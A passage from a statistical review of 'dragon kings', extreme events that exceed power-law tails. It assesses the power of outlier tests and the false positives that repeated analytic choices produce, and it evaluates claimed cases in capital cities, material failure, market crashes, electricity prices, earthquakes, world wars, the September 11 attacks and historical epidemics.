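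Power was slightly higher with 30 events than with 50, because an event of a given size is less likely to occur by chance in a shorter record. It was much lower with 15 events, but those simulations also used a smaller outlier. An ordinary sample of 15 has a 24% chance of containing an event that large, so the outlier would not have been significant even if the exponent were known exactly.

For a single outlier, most of the block statistics Wheatley and Sornette compared are equivalent, but the DK and Dixon statistics have less power because they depend on the gap between the largest and second-largest events.

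Some tests are much worse at detecting outliers that form a cluster. The inward test rejected in only 4% to 8% of samples with clustered outliers, no more often than it did in samples without outliers. The outward test did better because it starts at the bottom of the cluster, where the gap is, but its power fell from 91% with 50 events to 42% with 15. The table has no results for the DK-test, but Li and colleagues rate its masking and swamping as severe and say it cannot detect multiple outliers.

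The mixture test detected the cluster in at least 93% of samples at every sample size, including 15 events. That is a high rate for so few events, but the simulation suited the test unusually well because the outliers came from the bell curve that the test assumes, and about two-thirds of them were within 10% of its centre. The test can also detect a cluster that lies well inside the normal range of the background events, so a rejection does not show that any event lies above the tail.

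The scattered outliers were far larger than anything in the background, but the inward and outward tests missed them in 37% of samples of 15 events. These results also assume a power-law background. When Wheatley and Sornette gave the background a thinner tail, the tests based on sums lost power, while the DK and Dixon tests gained some. With 30 events, a direct comparison of the two distributions failed to detect the thinner tail in 60% to 80% of samples.

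Tests can miss large departures from a power law even in much longer records. Janczura and Weron fitted power laws to samples from a stretched exponential, whose largest events fall below the fitted line. With 1,000 observations, about 90 of them used in the fit, their test at the 5% level rejected the power law in about 6% of samples, barely above the 5% expected if the power law were true. With 5,000 observations, about 450 of them used in the fit, it rejected the power law in about 97%. These were negative dragon kings, but they show that a test can go from almost no power to almost complete power when the record grows fivefold.

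### How repeated choices create false positives

An analyst who finds nothing at first can test a different number of suspected dragon kings or compare them with a different number of smaller events, but each attempt is another chance of a false positive.

Pisarenko and Sornette suggest starting the DK-test with one suspect, then trying two, and so on. An analyst who tries one, two and three suspects at the 10% level and keeps the most significant result gets a false positive in about 18% of long records without dragon kings, instead of 10%. The rate would be higher still if the three tests did not share some spacings.

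Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2018), in *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers*, use test statistics that make the total error easy to calculate. Each one compares a single weighted spacing with all those below it. They prove that these statistics are independent when the data follow a pure power law. If an analyst performs k such tests, each at level a, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore

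$$1 - (1-a)^k$$

At the 10% level, five tests give a 41% chance of a false positive and ten give a 65% chance.

Wheatley and Sornette found that to keep the overall level of an outward test at 10% with up to five suspects, each step needed a level of about 2.5% to 2.8% with the max-sum statistic. Five independent tests would need a similar level, 2.1%. With the sum-sum statistic, each step could use a looser level of 5.5% to 6%, because the successive sums overlap heavily.

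The analyst also chooses the window length, which is the number of events in the test. In the DK-test, raising the threshold to the size of the next event is equivalent to shortening the window, so trying several thresholds has the same effect as trying several windows. Pisarenko and Sornette plot the p-value against the window length, starting with a window in which the top spacing has only two others for comparison. If an analyst tries this shortest window and a very long one and keeps the lower p-value, data from a pure power law give a false positive about 16% of the time at the 10% level. Trying the lengths in between raises the rate further.

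Wheatley and Sornette warn that the smallest p-value in a long sequence of tests is often significant by chance. As a rough rule for samples of 10 to 100 events, they require significant results at a run of consecutive window lengths equal to a tenth of the sample size, so a sample of 50 would need five in a row. They based the rule on simulations with the models in their paper, so it may not control the error rate for other kinds of data.

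The range used to fit the curve can have an even larger effect. Janczura and Weron's test rejected the power law in 6% of their samples of 1,000 from the stretched exponential when they fitted the curve between the top 10% and the top 1% of values. It rejected in 78% when they fitted between the top 25% and the top 2.5%, so an analyst could often change the result by choosing between the two ranges.

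### Pooling several records

Pisarenko and Sornette suggest combining dragon kings from different series, since each series contains so few. A simple way to do this is to calculate b times the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest events in each series, then add up the values. The ratio result implies that each value has an exponential distribution with mean 1 if its series follows a power law, whatever the series' length or exponent.

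With ten independent series and known exponents, the total has to exceed 15.7 to be significant at 5%, an average of 1.57 per series. The typical ratio (the geometric mean) then has to be 4.8 for b = 1, compared with 20 for a single series, and 19 for b = 0.53, compared with 285. If a mechanism makes the largest event ten times larger in all ten series, the power for b = 0.53 is more than 99%, compared with 17% for a single series.

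Pooling works much less well if the mechanism is rare. If it acts in only one of the ten series, the chance of a significant total is about 9%. The analyst also has to compare events within each series before combining the results, because putting all the events into one list can create false dragon kings when the series have different exponents.

Researchers may have no separate records to pool for the largest catastrophes. They can combine outbreaks from many towns or earthquakes from many faults, but there is only one record of world wars. Dividing it by region would not produce independent series, because the same war would appear in several of them.

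### Fixing the choices in advance

An analyst who chooses the threshold, the number of suspects and the test before seeing the data avoids the false positives that come from repeated attempts. This makes a significant result more credible, but it does not increase the test's power.

If the number of suspects is unknown, the analyst can instead fix a procedure for finding it. Bhattacharya and colleagues use an outward test. They set the significance level for each step in advance to keep the overall chance of a false positive at a chosen value, and they give a larger share of that chance to tests with few suspects.

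Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. If an analyst performs five tests and splits an overall 5% error rate equally among them, each test has a level of about 1%. For a single suspect and a known b, the required ratio then rises from 20 to 98 if b = 1, and from 285 to about 5,700 if b = 0.53.

More basically, nobody can make these choices blind for past catastrophes, because everyone knows which wars were the largest. Researchers could instead set the rules now and wait for new events, but on Clauset's fitted line, a war larger than the Second World War occurs only about once every 220 years on average, and most such wars would be far too small for the test to detect.

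### Measuring something other than total size

Each war has only one total but can provide many observations of how it grew. The escalation study by Clauset and colleagues has 1,415 year-to-year ratios of battle deaths for 188 civil wars and 97 for 18 interstate wars. If very large wars had an amplifying mechanism, these ratios should change once a war passed a certain size. In civil wars they did change, but towards de-escalation. Less deadly years tended to follow those with more than about 500 battle deaths.

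This kind of data lets an analyst test more than the largest total, and it bears directly on the mechanism. A comparison of the civil and interstate ratios found no significant difference (p = 0.16), but with only 97 interstate ratios, it could have missed a moderate one.

The data have other weaknesses. About 44% of the civil-war ratios are exactly 1, which Clauset and colleagues attribute largely to records that divide a total equally among several years. Annual figures also can't show escalation within weeks. Most importantly, a mechanism that operates only in the largest wars can't be detected in data that include none of those wars.

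### Why a non-significant result says little

A non-significant result is strong evidence against a mechanism only if the test would probably have detected it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a mechanism made the largest war on record ten times deadlier. The test has 17% power, so it would give a non-significant result 83% of the time with the mechanism and 95% of the time without it. Such a result should lower the analyst's probability only from 50% to 47%. If the mechanism made the war a hundred times deadlier, the probability would fall to 31%, which is still far from ruling it out.

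These figures apply only if the mechanism has already operated. Otherwise, the record contains no dragon king, and a non-significant result gives no information about whether one could occur.

Even if the second process imagined in the first section appeared once, the tests might not detect it. It would kill a billion people in a war 60 times as large as the Second World War, but the ratio test would give p = 0.11 even if the analyst knew the exponent exactly, so it would not reject the fitted power law.

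## Claimed cases in cities, materials, markets and earthquakes

Records of cities, cracking materials, markets and earthquakes contain hundreds or thousands of events, far more than the 51 wars. Their tails are also thinner, so a dragon king can be smaller and still stand out. For British cities, where b is about 1.5, a capital seven or eight times as large as the second city would be significant at the 5% level, compared with a factor of 285 for wars.

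### Capital cities

Pisarenko and Sornette tested the largest cities of 13 countries and counted a p-value below 0.10 as evidence of a dragon king. They used the U-test, which measures how far a city lies from the fitted line, and the DK-test, which compares the gap below the suspected cities with the gaps further down. They repeated the tests for six countries using agglomerations, which include a city's continuous suburbs.

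| Suspects | Places above the threshold | b | Lowest U-test p in the top ten | DK-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, city | 194 | 1.50 | 0.098 | Below 0.10 with five or more following gaps |
| London, agglomeration | 116 | 0.98 | 0.52 | Never below 0.10 |
| Moscow and St Petersburg, cities | 63 | 1.56 | 0.21 | Below 0.10 with three or more following gaps |
| Paris, city | 39 | 1.84 | 0.12 | Never below 0.10 |
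| Paris, agglomeration | 37 | 1.33 | 0.145 | Below 0.10 with four or more following gaps |
| New York, city | 283 | 1.41 | 0.40 | Never below 0.10 |
| Berlin, city | 55 | 1.32 | 0.43 | Never below 0.10 |

London is a borderline case. The line fitted to the other British cities predicts 0.10 cities with at least London's 7.6 million people, which gives a p-value of 0.098. When Pisarenko and Sornette included suburbs, London grew to 8.3 million, but the exponent fell to 0.98 and the p-value rose to 0.52. Other British cities probably gained proportionally more from their suburbs than London. If London owes its size to being the capital, counting suburbs should not make the evidence for this disappear.

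The two tests disagree about Russia because cities just smaller than St Petersburg become rarer with size faster than the fitted line predicts. The gaps between them are therefore small, which makes the gap above them look wide. Moscow is not far above the line. Pisarenko and Sornette acknowledge that a lognormal might fit Russian cities better, in which case the DK-test would not apply.

Paris has the most striking result, a DK-test p-value of 0.007 among French agglomerations. But if the tail exponent b were 1.33, a p-value that low would require Paris to be about 41 times as large as the next agglomeration, which would then have fewer than 250,000 people. Lyon and Marseille each have more than a million. The low p-value must therefore come from comparing Paris with agglomerations whose sizes fall off much faster than the fitted line. The U-test, which uses the fitted line, gives a p-value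 of 0.145.

Whether a German city counts as a dragon king can depend on which other cities are included in the test. Berlin does not stand out among the 55 largest. But when Pisarenko and Sornette used only the 15 largest and treated four of them as suspected dragon kings, the fitted power-law exponent rose from 1.3 to 4.5, and all four qualified, with p-values below 0.003.

These mixed results prove very little. Leaving aside the second German analysis, the DK-test found dragon kings in two of the 13 countries, Britain and Russia. If every country's cities followed a pure power law and each country were tested only once at the 10% level, there would still be a 38% chance of at least two such results. Pisarenko and Sornette also repeated the test with many different numbers of following gaps, which makes false positives more likely. Among the six countries with agglomeration data, the DK-test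 gave a p-value below 0.10 for four: France, Brazil, Canada and the United States. Canada's p-value was that low with only one number of gaps, and that of the United States only when Pisarenko and Sornette compared New York, Los Angeles and Chicago with just the next 11 agglomerations.

The record does not rule out a special mechanism for capitals either. If centralised government doubled the population of a country's largest city, the chance of a p-value below 0.10 would rise only from 10% to 28% with b = 1.5, so most affected capitals would still have p-values above 0.10.

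### The final break of a loaded material

The breaking of a material under stress is the clearest physical case, though Sornette gives no p-value for it. In his chart of sound bursts from composite samples, the power law looks similar at every stage of the samples' lives. But the chart marks the final break only with an arrow, without a measured energy, and Sornette cites the loud snap as evidence that the break was much larger than the earlier bursts.

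Other experiments suggest that the difference is large enough to make a formal test almost unnecessary. According to *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings*, the last burst in rock-fracture experiments is many orders of magnitude larger than all the earlier ones. Under a power law with b = 2/3, the value for earthquake energies, the largest burst has a 1% chance of being at least 1,000 times the second largest. Experimenters can repeat the measurement on many samples, and the chance of this happening in three independent samples is one in a million.

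The mechanism follows from basic mechanics. Li and colleagues describe a bar with cross-section A that a constant force F slowly stretches. The stress is F/A, so any loss of material increases the stress on what remains, which then wears away faster:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\left(\frac{F}{A}\right)^n, \qquad A(t) \propto (t_c - t)^{1/(n+1)}$$

The bar breaks at time t_c. If n is 3, it loses half of its cross-section in the last sixteenth of its life. The geophysicist Xinglin Lei identified two routes to failure in rocks. In one, small cracks appear at an accelerating rate, and in the other, the fracture jumps from small structures in the rock to larger ones.

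The acceleration also makes some failures predictable. Engineers steadily increased the stress on carbon-composite pressure tanks for rockets and recorded the bursts of sound from the material. Sornette and his colleagues fitted a model of accelerating damage to the pattern of bursts. He says the European aerospace industry routinely uses this method to assess the reliability of composite structures.

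These experiments are little help in estimating how often catastrophes happen elsewhere, because the experimenter applies enough stress to guarantee a break. Every sample tested to the end therefore produces a dragon king. Nobody knows whether a market or a fault is under comparable stress.

### Crashes, insured losses and electricity prices

Anders Johansen and Sornette looked for dragon kings in drawdowns, the losses from a peak to the next low, because daily returns split a crash into separate falls. They fitted a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail than a power law, to 1,495 drawdowns in the Nasdaq index from 1971 to 2000. Sornette reports that the curve describes about 99% of the drawdowns, and that a test rejects, at the 99.9% confidence level, the hypothesis that the rest come from the same distribution. Johansen and Sornette also found outliers in currency, bond and commodity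 markets and in the shares of 30 large American companies. Li and colleagues estimate that extreme drawdowns occur 10 to 100 times as often as the fitted curves predict.

Janczura and Weron repeated the Nasdaq analysis with 7,661 daily closing values and found 1,543 drawdowns. They fitted a stretched exponential to all of them, and its shape was almost the same as that of Johansen and Sornette's curve. But nearly all of the largest 10%, about 150 drawdowns, deviated significantly from the fit. The most likely explanation for so many deviations is that the curve is wrong, not that a few crashes are special.

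They then fitted the same type of curve to the largest 10% of drawdowns, leaving out the top 1% so that the crashes could not pull the curve towards themselves. Even the worst crashes now fell within the 95% interval. The test tends to classify the single largest event as an outlier too often, so the fact that it did not do so here is fairly strong evidence against dragon kings in this index. Feedback might also have enlarged many of the drawdowns used in the fit, but then crashes would not differ in kind from other bad falls.

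Li and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of drawdowns within the trading day, in which Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette reported dragon kings alongside power-law scaling. A power law is harder to exceed than a stretched exponential, so the finding partly answers the objection that the original curve's tail was too thin. But the falls in this study were much shorter than the crashes of 1987 and 2000, so it does not show that either crash lies above a power law fitted to other falls lasting several days.

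Janczura and Weron's finding that the largest insured losses in the United States were not outliers also came from fitting only the upper tail. Their tail exponent was 0.97. An earlier fit to all the losses of the 1990s had given an exponent about twice as large and had made the largest losses look like outliers.

Electricity prices gave a very different result in a study by Janczura and Weron, which covered about 1,100 days from 2007 to 2009 in Germany and in New South Wales, Australia. They removed seasonal patterns and examined the day-to-day price change for each hour separately. Price changes were significantly above the fitted power law for nearly every daytime hour in New South Wales, but only for night hours in Germany, particularly 4 a.m.

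Chance could explain the German result more easily than the Australian one. Even when the power law is correct, the largest value lies above the interval in about 16% of samples, so we would expect this in about four of the 24 hours. The Australian outliers are too widespread to be explained this way, although the hours are not independent tests, because one very hot day can affect many of them.

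The market's rules provide a mechanism for price spikes. Suppliers with low costs run first, so a small increase in demand hardly changes the price when demand is low, but can raise it sharply when demand is high because the next supplier may be far more expensive. Electricity is also difficult to store, and some buyers routinely bid the maximum allowed price to make sure they are supplied. This carries little risk because everyone normally pays the much lower market price. But when supply runs short, the price can rise to a hundred times its usual level within hours. The explanation isn't circular, because it can be worked out from the auction rules without looking at how often spikes occur.

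### Forecasting crashes from accelerating oscillations

Sornette's best evidence that stock market crashes have their own mechanism would be a method that predicts them. Johansen and Sornette found that about two-thirds of their outliers were crashes that followed bubbles. They attribute the bubbles to feedback, such as investors imitating one another or buying because prices have risen. Sornette adapted the model of accelerating damage in materials to look for this feedback. A standard version of the formula for the price p is

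$$\ln p(t) = A + (t_c - t)^m\,[\,B + C\cos(\omega \ln (t_c - t) + \phi)\,]$$

With m between 0 and 1 and B negative, the price rises faster and faster towards the critical time t_c, when the bubble should end. The cosine adds oscillations that shorten by a constant factor. For example, if each is half as long as the one before, peaks might occur 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before t_c. Researchers call the pattern log-periodic because it repeats on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining.

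The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and a bubble usually contains only a few visible oscillations, so very different curves can fit the same prices about equally well. In 2006, George Chang and James Feigenbaum found that S&P 500 data from before the October 1987 crash contained almost no information about the frequency of the oscillations, the feature that earlier studies had emphasised most. They studied only one crash, but it was one of the cases that had made the method look convincing.

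At least one published forecast clearly failed. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou applied a version of the method for falling markets to the S&P 500. They predicted a rally until early 2003, followed by a severe decline lasting until the first half of 2004. The index instead began a lasting recovery in March 2003 and finished the year about 26% higher. However, Sornette's warning about Chinese shares in October 2007 was apparently successful.

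One success and one failure are too few to establish how accurate the method is. To assess it fairly, researchers would need to publish every forecast in advance with a date range, then compare the hit rate with how often markets peak in randomly chosen periods of the same length. Even if the method dated the ends of bubbles well, that would not show that crashes are dragon kings, because Sornette accepts that some bubbles end without a crash.

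Janczura and Weron call the claim that dragon kings are more predictable "controversial" and say it requires proof. They do mention some success in predicting when electricity prices will spike. Those forecasts use information about how close power stations are to capacity, so they depend on measuring a known cause, not on finding a pattern in past prices.

### Characteristic earthquakes

Seismologists have debated a claim much like Sornette's since the 1980s. David Schwartz and Kevin Coppersmith proposed in 1984 that a fault segment tends to produce "characteristic" earthquakes of about the same size, because the whole segment breaks each time. Both ideas imply that a fault has more large earthquakes than the Gutenberg–Richter line for its smaller ones predicts, but a dragon king doesn't have to recur or stay within one segment.

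The characteristic model's forecasts have done badly in tests. Parkfield in California had six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 from the 1850s onwards, and seismologists used their spacing to predict the next one. It came in 2004, more than ten years after the forecast's 95% interval ended. McCann and colleagues published a map in 1979 of where large earthquakes were most likely, but Kagan and Jackson later found that more of them had occurred in the zones with low ratings. A revised model also failed. Li and colleagues, who support the dragon-king theory, concede that one could conclude the characteristic hypothesis is unsupported.

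Dividing faults into segments can also make planners underestimate the danger. In the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, at least three main segments broke together. Earlier hazard calculations had assumed that segments would break separately, which made a magnitude of 9 seem essentially impossible.

Some earthquake records appear to contain an excess of large events. David Amitrano found a significant deviation from the power law above magnitude 6 in California earthquakes from 1990 to 2010. But Field and Page found that the Gutenberg–Richter law could explain the data for the southern San Andreas fault without characteristic earthquakes, although they called for more work on how robust this result was. Ian Main and Mark Naylor judged the overall evidence inconclusive.

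Supporters also cite a 2004 result by Pisarenko and Sornette, who found that earthquakes in 14 subduction zones followed a different distribution above a magnitude of about 8.1. Li and colleagues use this as evidence that great earthquakes may be special, but they also list it among the cases where the tail bends down, which means that great earthquakes are rarer than the fitted power law predicts, not more common. The bend may occur because a rupture that has broken through the full depth of the brittle crust can grow only along the fault. In the terms of the DK-test, these earthquakes would be negative dragon kings.

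Sornette and Ouillon conceded in 2012 that great earthquakes were not confirmed as dragon kings. Most of the evidence came from zones that researchers had drawn around known faults or large earthquakes, and nobody had shown that the gaps were too wide to be due to chance. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that seismologists had still not done any targeted tests.

In their own charts, whether the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China looks like an outlier depends on the zone and period chosen. They counted earthquakes within radii of 100 to 2,000 kilometres of the epicentre over 10, 20 or 30 years. Wenchuan looked like an outlier in every combination except the largest, 2,000 kilometres and 30 years. A small zone centred on a great earthquake necessarily contains that earthquake but may include few others of comparable size.

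Aftershocks create a further bias. A mainshock is typically about 1.2 magnitude units larger than its largest aftershock. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, the chance of a gap at least that wide between the two largest of a set of independent events is

$$10^{-1.2} \approx 0.06$$

An ordinary mainshock will therefore often look close to significant when compared with its own aftershocks, partly because seismologists only call an earthquake an aftershock if it is smaller than the mainshock. Helmstetter and Sornette showed in 2003 that the gap of 1.2 doesn't require a special mechanism, because it appears in a model where earthquakes of all sizes follow the same power law and trigger one another.

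### Haicheng and Tangshan

Li and Sornette ran a targeted test in *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings*. The Haicheng earthquake struck north-east China in February 1975, after many foreshocks had led officials to evacuate the area. The Tangshan earthquake followed 17 months later without an official warning and killed nearly 240,000 people.

Li and Sornette identified earthquake clusters by computer instead of drawing zones by hand, and tried a range of density thresholds for the cluster boundaries. Within each cluster, they applied an inward test with the max-robust-sum statistic and compared the result with 10,000 simulations of the Gutenberg–Richter law. The table gives the range of p-values for three density thresholds, first with the local magnitude used in the Chinese catalogue and then with moment magnitude, which measures the overall size of the rupture.

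| Mainshock and magnitude | Compared with earlier events | Compared with later events | Compared with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haicheng, local 7.4 | 0.006–0.010 | 0.056–0.076 | 0.047–0.060 |
| Haicheng, moment 7.0 | 0.009–0.014 | 0.110–0.154 | 0.119–0.155 |
| Tangshan, local 7.9 | 0.039–0.053 | 0.019–0.031 | 0.023–0.034 |
| Tangshan, moment 7.5 | 0.113–0.141 | 0.064–0.095 | 0.070–0.105 |

The Tangshan earthquake is no longer significant at the 5% level in any comparison when its moment magnitude is used. Li and Sornette prefer local magnitude because the catalogue uses it for most of the smaller earthquakes, and a fair comparison needs a single scale. This is reasonable, but local magnitude is sensitive to high-frequency shaking, so Tangshan may have been unusual in how violently it shook the ground rather than in the size of its rupture.

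The strongest result comes from comparing the Haicheng earthquake with earlier earthquakes, because the p-value is below 0.015 on either scale and the comparison avoids the bias from aftershocks. Comparing it with later earthquakes gives p-values close to the 0.06 expected for an ordinary mainshock.

Even the strong result has weaknesses. Li and Sornette warn that they had few earlier earthquakes from which to estimate the background. They also drew the clusters from a catalogue that runs to 2024, so the mainshocks and their aftershocks helped determine which earlier earthquakes were included, and nobody could have drawn the same boundaries in January 1975, before either earthquake. They chose Haicheng and Tangshan because both were already famous for their size, so the p-values do not account for all the clusters in China that never had a great earthquake.

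They also tested four other earthquakes, including Wenchuan and Tohoku, and nearly all the p-values were 0.02 or less. But for these four they skipped the clustering step and used the aftershock zones or the areas around injection wells, and they describe the results only as motivation for further work. Two of the four, at industrial sites in South Korea and Iceland, had magnitudes of just 5.2 and 4.2, so if they are dragon kings, the term can cover earthquakes that are unusual for their surroundings but not great earthquakes.

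The evidence on mechanism is indirect. Li and Sornette attribute the Haicheng earthquake to fluids that gradually weakened the fault, and the Tangshan earthquake to a rupture that spread across several segments. Field observations support both explanations, but Li and Sornette drew these connections after the fact, and they accept that a statistical anomaly does not prove a mechanism.

An earthquake can also be partly predictable without being a dragon king. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) defines predictability as the amount by which earlier observations reduce uncertainty about future earthquakes, and notes that the Gutenberg–Richter law does not specify whether magnitudes depend on earlier events. Suppose 10% of all earthquakes exceed some magnitude, but 30% of those that follow a swarm of small earthquakes do. If 10% of earthquakes follow a swarm, about 8% of the others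 exceed that magnitude. A swarm would then be a useful warning even if the overall distribution followed the Gutenberg–Richter law exactly. Haicheng's foreshocks could therefore have justified the evacuation whether or not the earthquake was a dragon king.

### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the cases separately for unusual size and for a separate mechanism, with 1 as the strongest.

| Case | Evidence of unusual size | Evidence of a separate mechanism |
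|---|---|---|
| Final break of materials | 1: far larger than earlier bursts in repeated experiments, though without a formal test | 1: follows from mechanics, and engineers use it to predict failure |
| Electricity prices, New South Wales | 2: outliers in nearly every daytime hour | 2: follows from the auction rules and shortages of supply |
| Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes | 3: Haicheng significant on both magnitude scales, Tangshan on one | 4: simulations and field evidence, matched to the events afterwards |
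| Paris and other capitals | 4: p = 0.007 for Paris on one test, 0.145 on the other | 5: centralised government, proposed afterwards |
| Stock market crashes | 5: outliers from one curve but not from a better-fitting one | 3: feedback is plausible, but its forecasting record is unproven |
| Insured catastrophe losses | 6: none above the fitted tail | 6: none needed |

Stock market crashes rank higher for mechanism than for size because investors copy one another and sell when prices fall, whether or not the resulting crashes lie above the tail. Paris ranks below Haicheng because its p-value is no longer low when the fitted line is used, while Haicheng's stays low under a different magnitude scale. The order of these two is uncertain because researchers in both studies chose their suspected dragon kings after seeing how large they were.

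## Wars, terrorist attacks, epidemics and nuclear accidents

The largest war, terrorist attack, epidemic and nuclear accident on record are each about as large as the fitted tail predicts. Researchers have still claimed dragon kings among epidemics and nuclear accidents, but both claims depend on which smaller events they used for comparison.

One way to check a record is to use the fitted tail to calculate the expected number of events at least as large as the largest one observed. If that number is close to 1, the largest event is not surprising.

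### The two world wars

Clauset's fitted power law predicts 0.8 wars at least as deadly as the Second World War, as an earlier section found. The First World War killed about 8.6 million soldiers, according to the same catalogue. The power law predicts 1.2 wars at least that deadly. There were two, and two or more would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Two large wars can mask each other when tested separately, so it is better to test the two world wars together. The next largest war in the catalogue, between Iran and Iraq, killed about 1.25 million soldiers, far fewer than the First World War. Even so, the DK-test with both world wars as suspects is not significant (p of about 0.3).

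The world wars also came close together, but neither the violence of that period nor the peace that followed requires a change in how wars arise. To test whether the early twentieth century was unusually dangerous, Clauset counted large wars, defined as the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then kept the historical starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the record. About 11% of these simulated histories had ten or more large wars within 27 years, and 62% had a 64-year period with five or fewer.

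This test also has little power. Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. The test could easily have missed a moderate change in the process.

### Does the tail of war sizes bend down?

The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky claimed that the largest wars fall below the power law. If so, the world wars would be negative dragon kings, and extrapolating the power law would overstate the danger of even larger wars.

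The choice of threshold can produce this result. Of the 95 wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, 51 had at least 7,061, so the tail exponent between those two sizes is about 0.32. Extending a power law with this exponent to larger wars predicts four as deadly as the Second World War, but there was only one. There is no such shortfall relative to the steeper power law that Clauset fitted above 7,061 deaths.

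A real bend at larger sizes would be very hard to detect. Clauset's line has no upper limit, but it gives a 47% chance that none of 51 wars would kill more than 20 million soldiers. If no war could exceed that size, it would take more than five further centuries of war at the historical rate to reject the line at the 5% level.

Curves that bend down on logarithmic axes can fit the war data about as well as a power law. González-Val could not reject a lognormal, whose tail gets steadily steeper on those axes.

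The evidence for a bend is better for civil wars. The largest ones tend to de-escalate, so civil wars do not follow the power law for interstate wars. Clauset and colleagues saw this de-escalation in yearly death counts rather than inferring it from the shape of the tail. They suggest that a shortage of people able to fight, war fatigue or international pressure might cause it.

### A flatter stretch in annual war deaths

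Vasco Grilo, who has written about the risk of human extinction from war, looked at annual war deaths as a share of world population. In his reading, the chance of exceeding a given share falls more slowly between 0.01% and 0.1% than it does below 0.01%, then falls faster above 0.1%. For a world population of eight billion, that middle range is 800,000 to 8 million deaths a year.

A group of unusually large events of similar size would produce this shape. Suppose the tail exponent is 1 below 0.01%, 0.3 in the flatter stretch from 0.01% to 0.1%, and 2 above that. Years with more than 0.1% of the population killed would then be five times as common as the line extended from the less deadly years predicts. Above 0.1% the curve would fall faster than the line and meet it again at about 0.5%, and deadlier years would be rarer than predicted.

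Some years could therefore lie above the extrapolated tail, which is half of the definition of a dragon king. But the shape doesn't show whether those years had a different mechanism. A simpler explanation is that one long war can supply several entries of similar size, which are not independent. The Second World War, for example, killed an average of 2.8 million soldiers a year for six years, with each year's deaths equal to about 0.12% of the 2.3 billion people then alive. So the two world wars could produce a flatter stretch in the annual data even if neither is unusual when counted as one event.

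Clauset objects that dividing by world population treats everyone as equally likely to contribute to a war. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would increase the expected violence of a war in Yemen.

### How wars become large

A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. Clauset and colleagues found that duration accounts for only about 15% of the variation in size. When they simulated interstate wars by multiplying a typical first-year toll by the war's length, they got too few large wars, and they had to include escalation to match the record.

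In each additional year of a conflict, the annual toll has about a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of increasing at least tenfold. A few years of such escalation in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one.

Escalation is an amplifying mechanism, but it doesn't make the largest wars dragon kings, because small wars escalate in the same way. Simulations with one random change in intensity per year still produced slightly too few of the very largest wars, while those with two changes per year matched the record closely. The researchers gave the second change to every simulated war, whatever its size, so the closer match isn't evidence of an extra process in the largest wars. Other versions of their model also worked.

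The largest wars could still grow by a process that smaller ones lack, for example if wars drew in allies only after passing a certain size. Clauset and colleagues cite the alliances that spread the First World War across Europe as an example of escalation, but their yearly data begin in 1946, too late to show whether either world war grew this way.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The attack on New York killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest, a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how likely an attack that large was, given 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007.

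They removed the New York attack from the data so it could not influence the fit. They drew thousands of new samples from the remaining attacks, with some attacks appearing several times and others not at all. They fitted a tail to each sample, calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more, and averaged the results. The spread of the results across samples shows how uncertain the fit is.

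| Fitted tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data could not distinguish between the three types of curve. Clauset and Woodard conclude that the attack was not an outlier, but they suggest a strict standard for calling an event unlikely, a probability below 1%. The lognormal result is close to the 10% threshold that Pisarenko and Sornette use for dragon kings.

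A test based on the gap between the two largest attacks gives a different result. The density exponent is 2.4, so b is 1.4, and under the power law the chance that the largest attack is at least 5.5 times as deadly as the second is 5.5 to the power of −1.4, or about 9%. The largest attack would just qualify as a dragon king by Pisarenko and Sornette's convention. The gap is wide partly because the Sinjar bombing was small for a second-largest attack. The power law predicts about four attacks with at least 500 deaths, and there were two. If the Sinjar bombing had killed 800 people, the chance would be 18%.

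Most victims of the September 11 attacks died when two damaged skyscrapers collapsed, which suggests a possible mechanism for the high death toll. That might make the attacks a dragon, in this report's terms, but the toll isn't clearly large enough to make them a king.

Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned whether attacks are independent and come from a single distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also questions how useful long historical trends are for predicting rare attacks. The annual number of attacks rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%, and a fit to attacks before 2001 gave a similar probability.

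Fitting different kinds of attack together probably made the New York attack look more unusual than it was. International attacks, in which the attacker and target come from different countries, have a heavier tail, with b of about 0.93. Fitting only international attacks raises the estimated chance of an attack this large to 48%.

### Epidemics since 429 BC

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens to Covid-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, with 137.5 million deaths, accounts for 39% of the total.

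A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths has a shape parameter of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.62, with a range of 0.47 to 0.91 within one standard error of the shape parameter.

As in their study of wars, Cirillo and Taleb avoided an infinite mean by fitting the curve to transformed death tolls that allow for the size of the world population. If Y is the actual toll, L the lowest toll included and H the world population, the transformed toll Z is

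$$Z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right)$$

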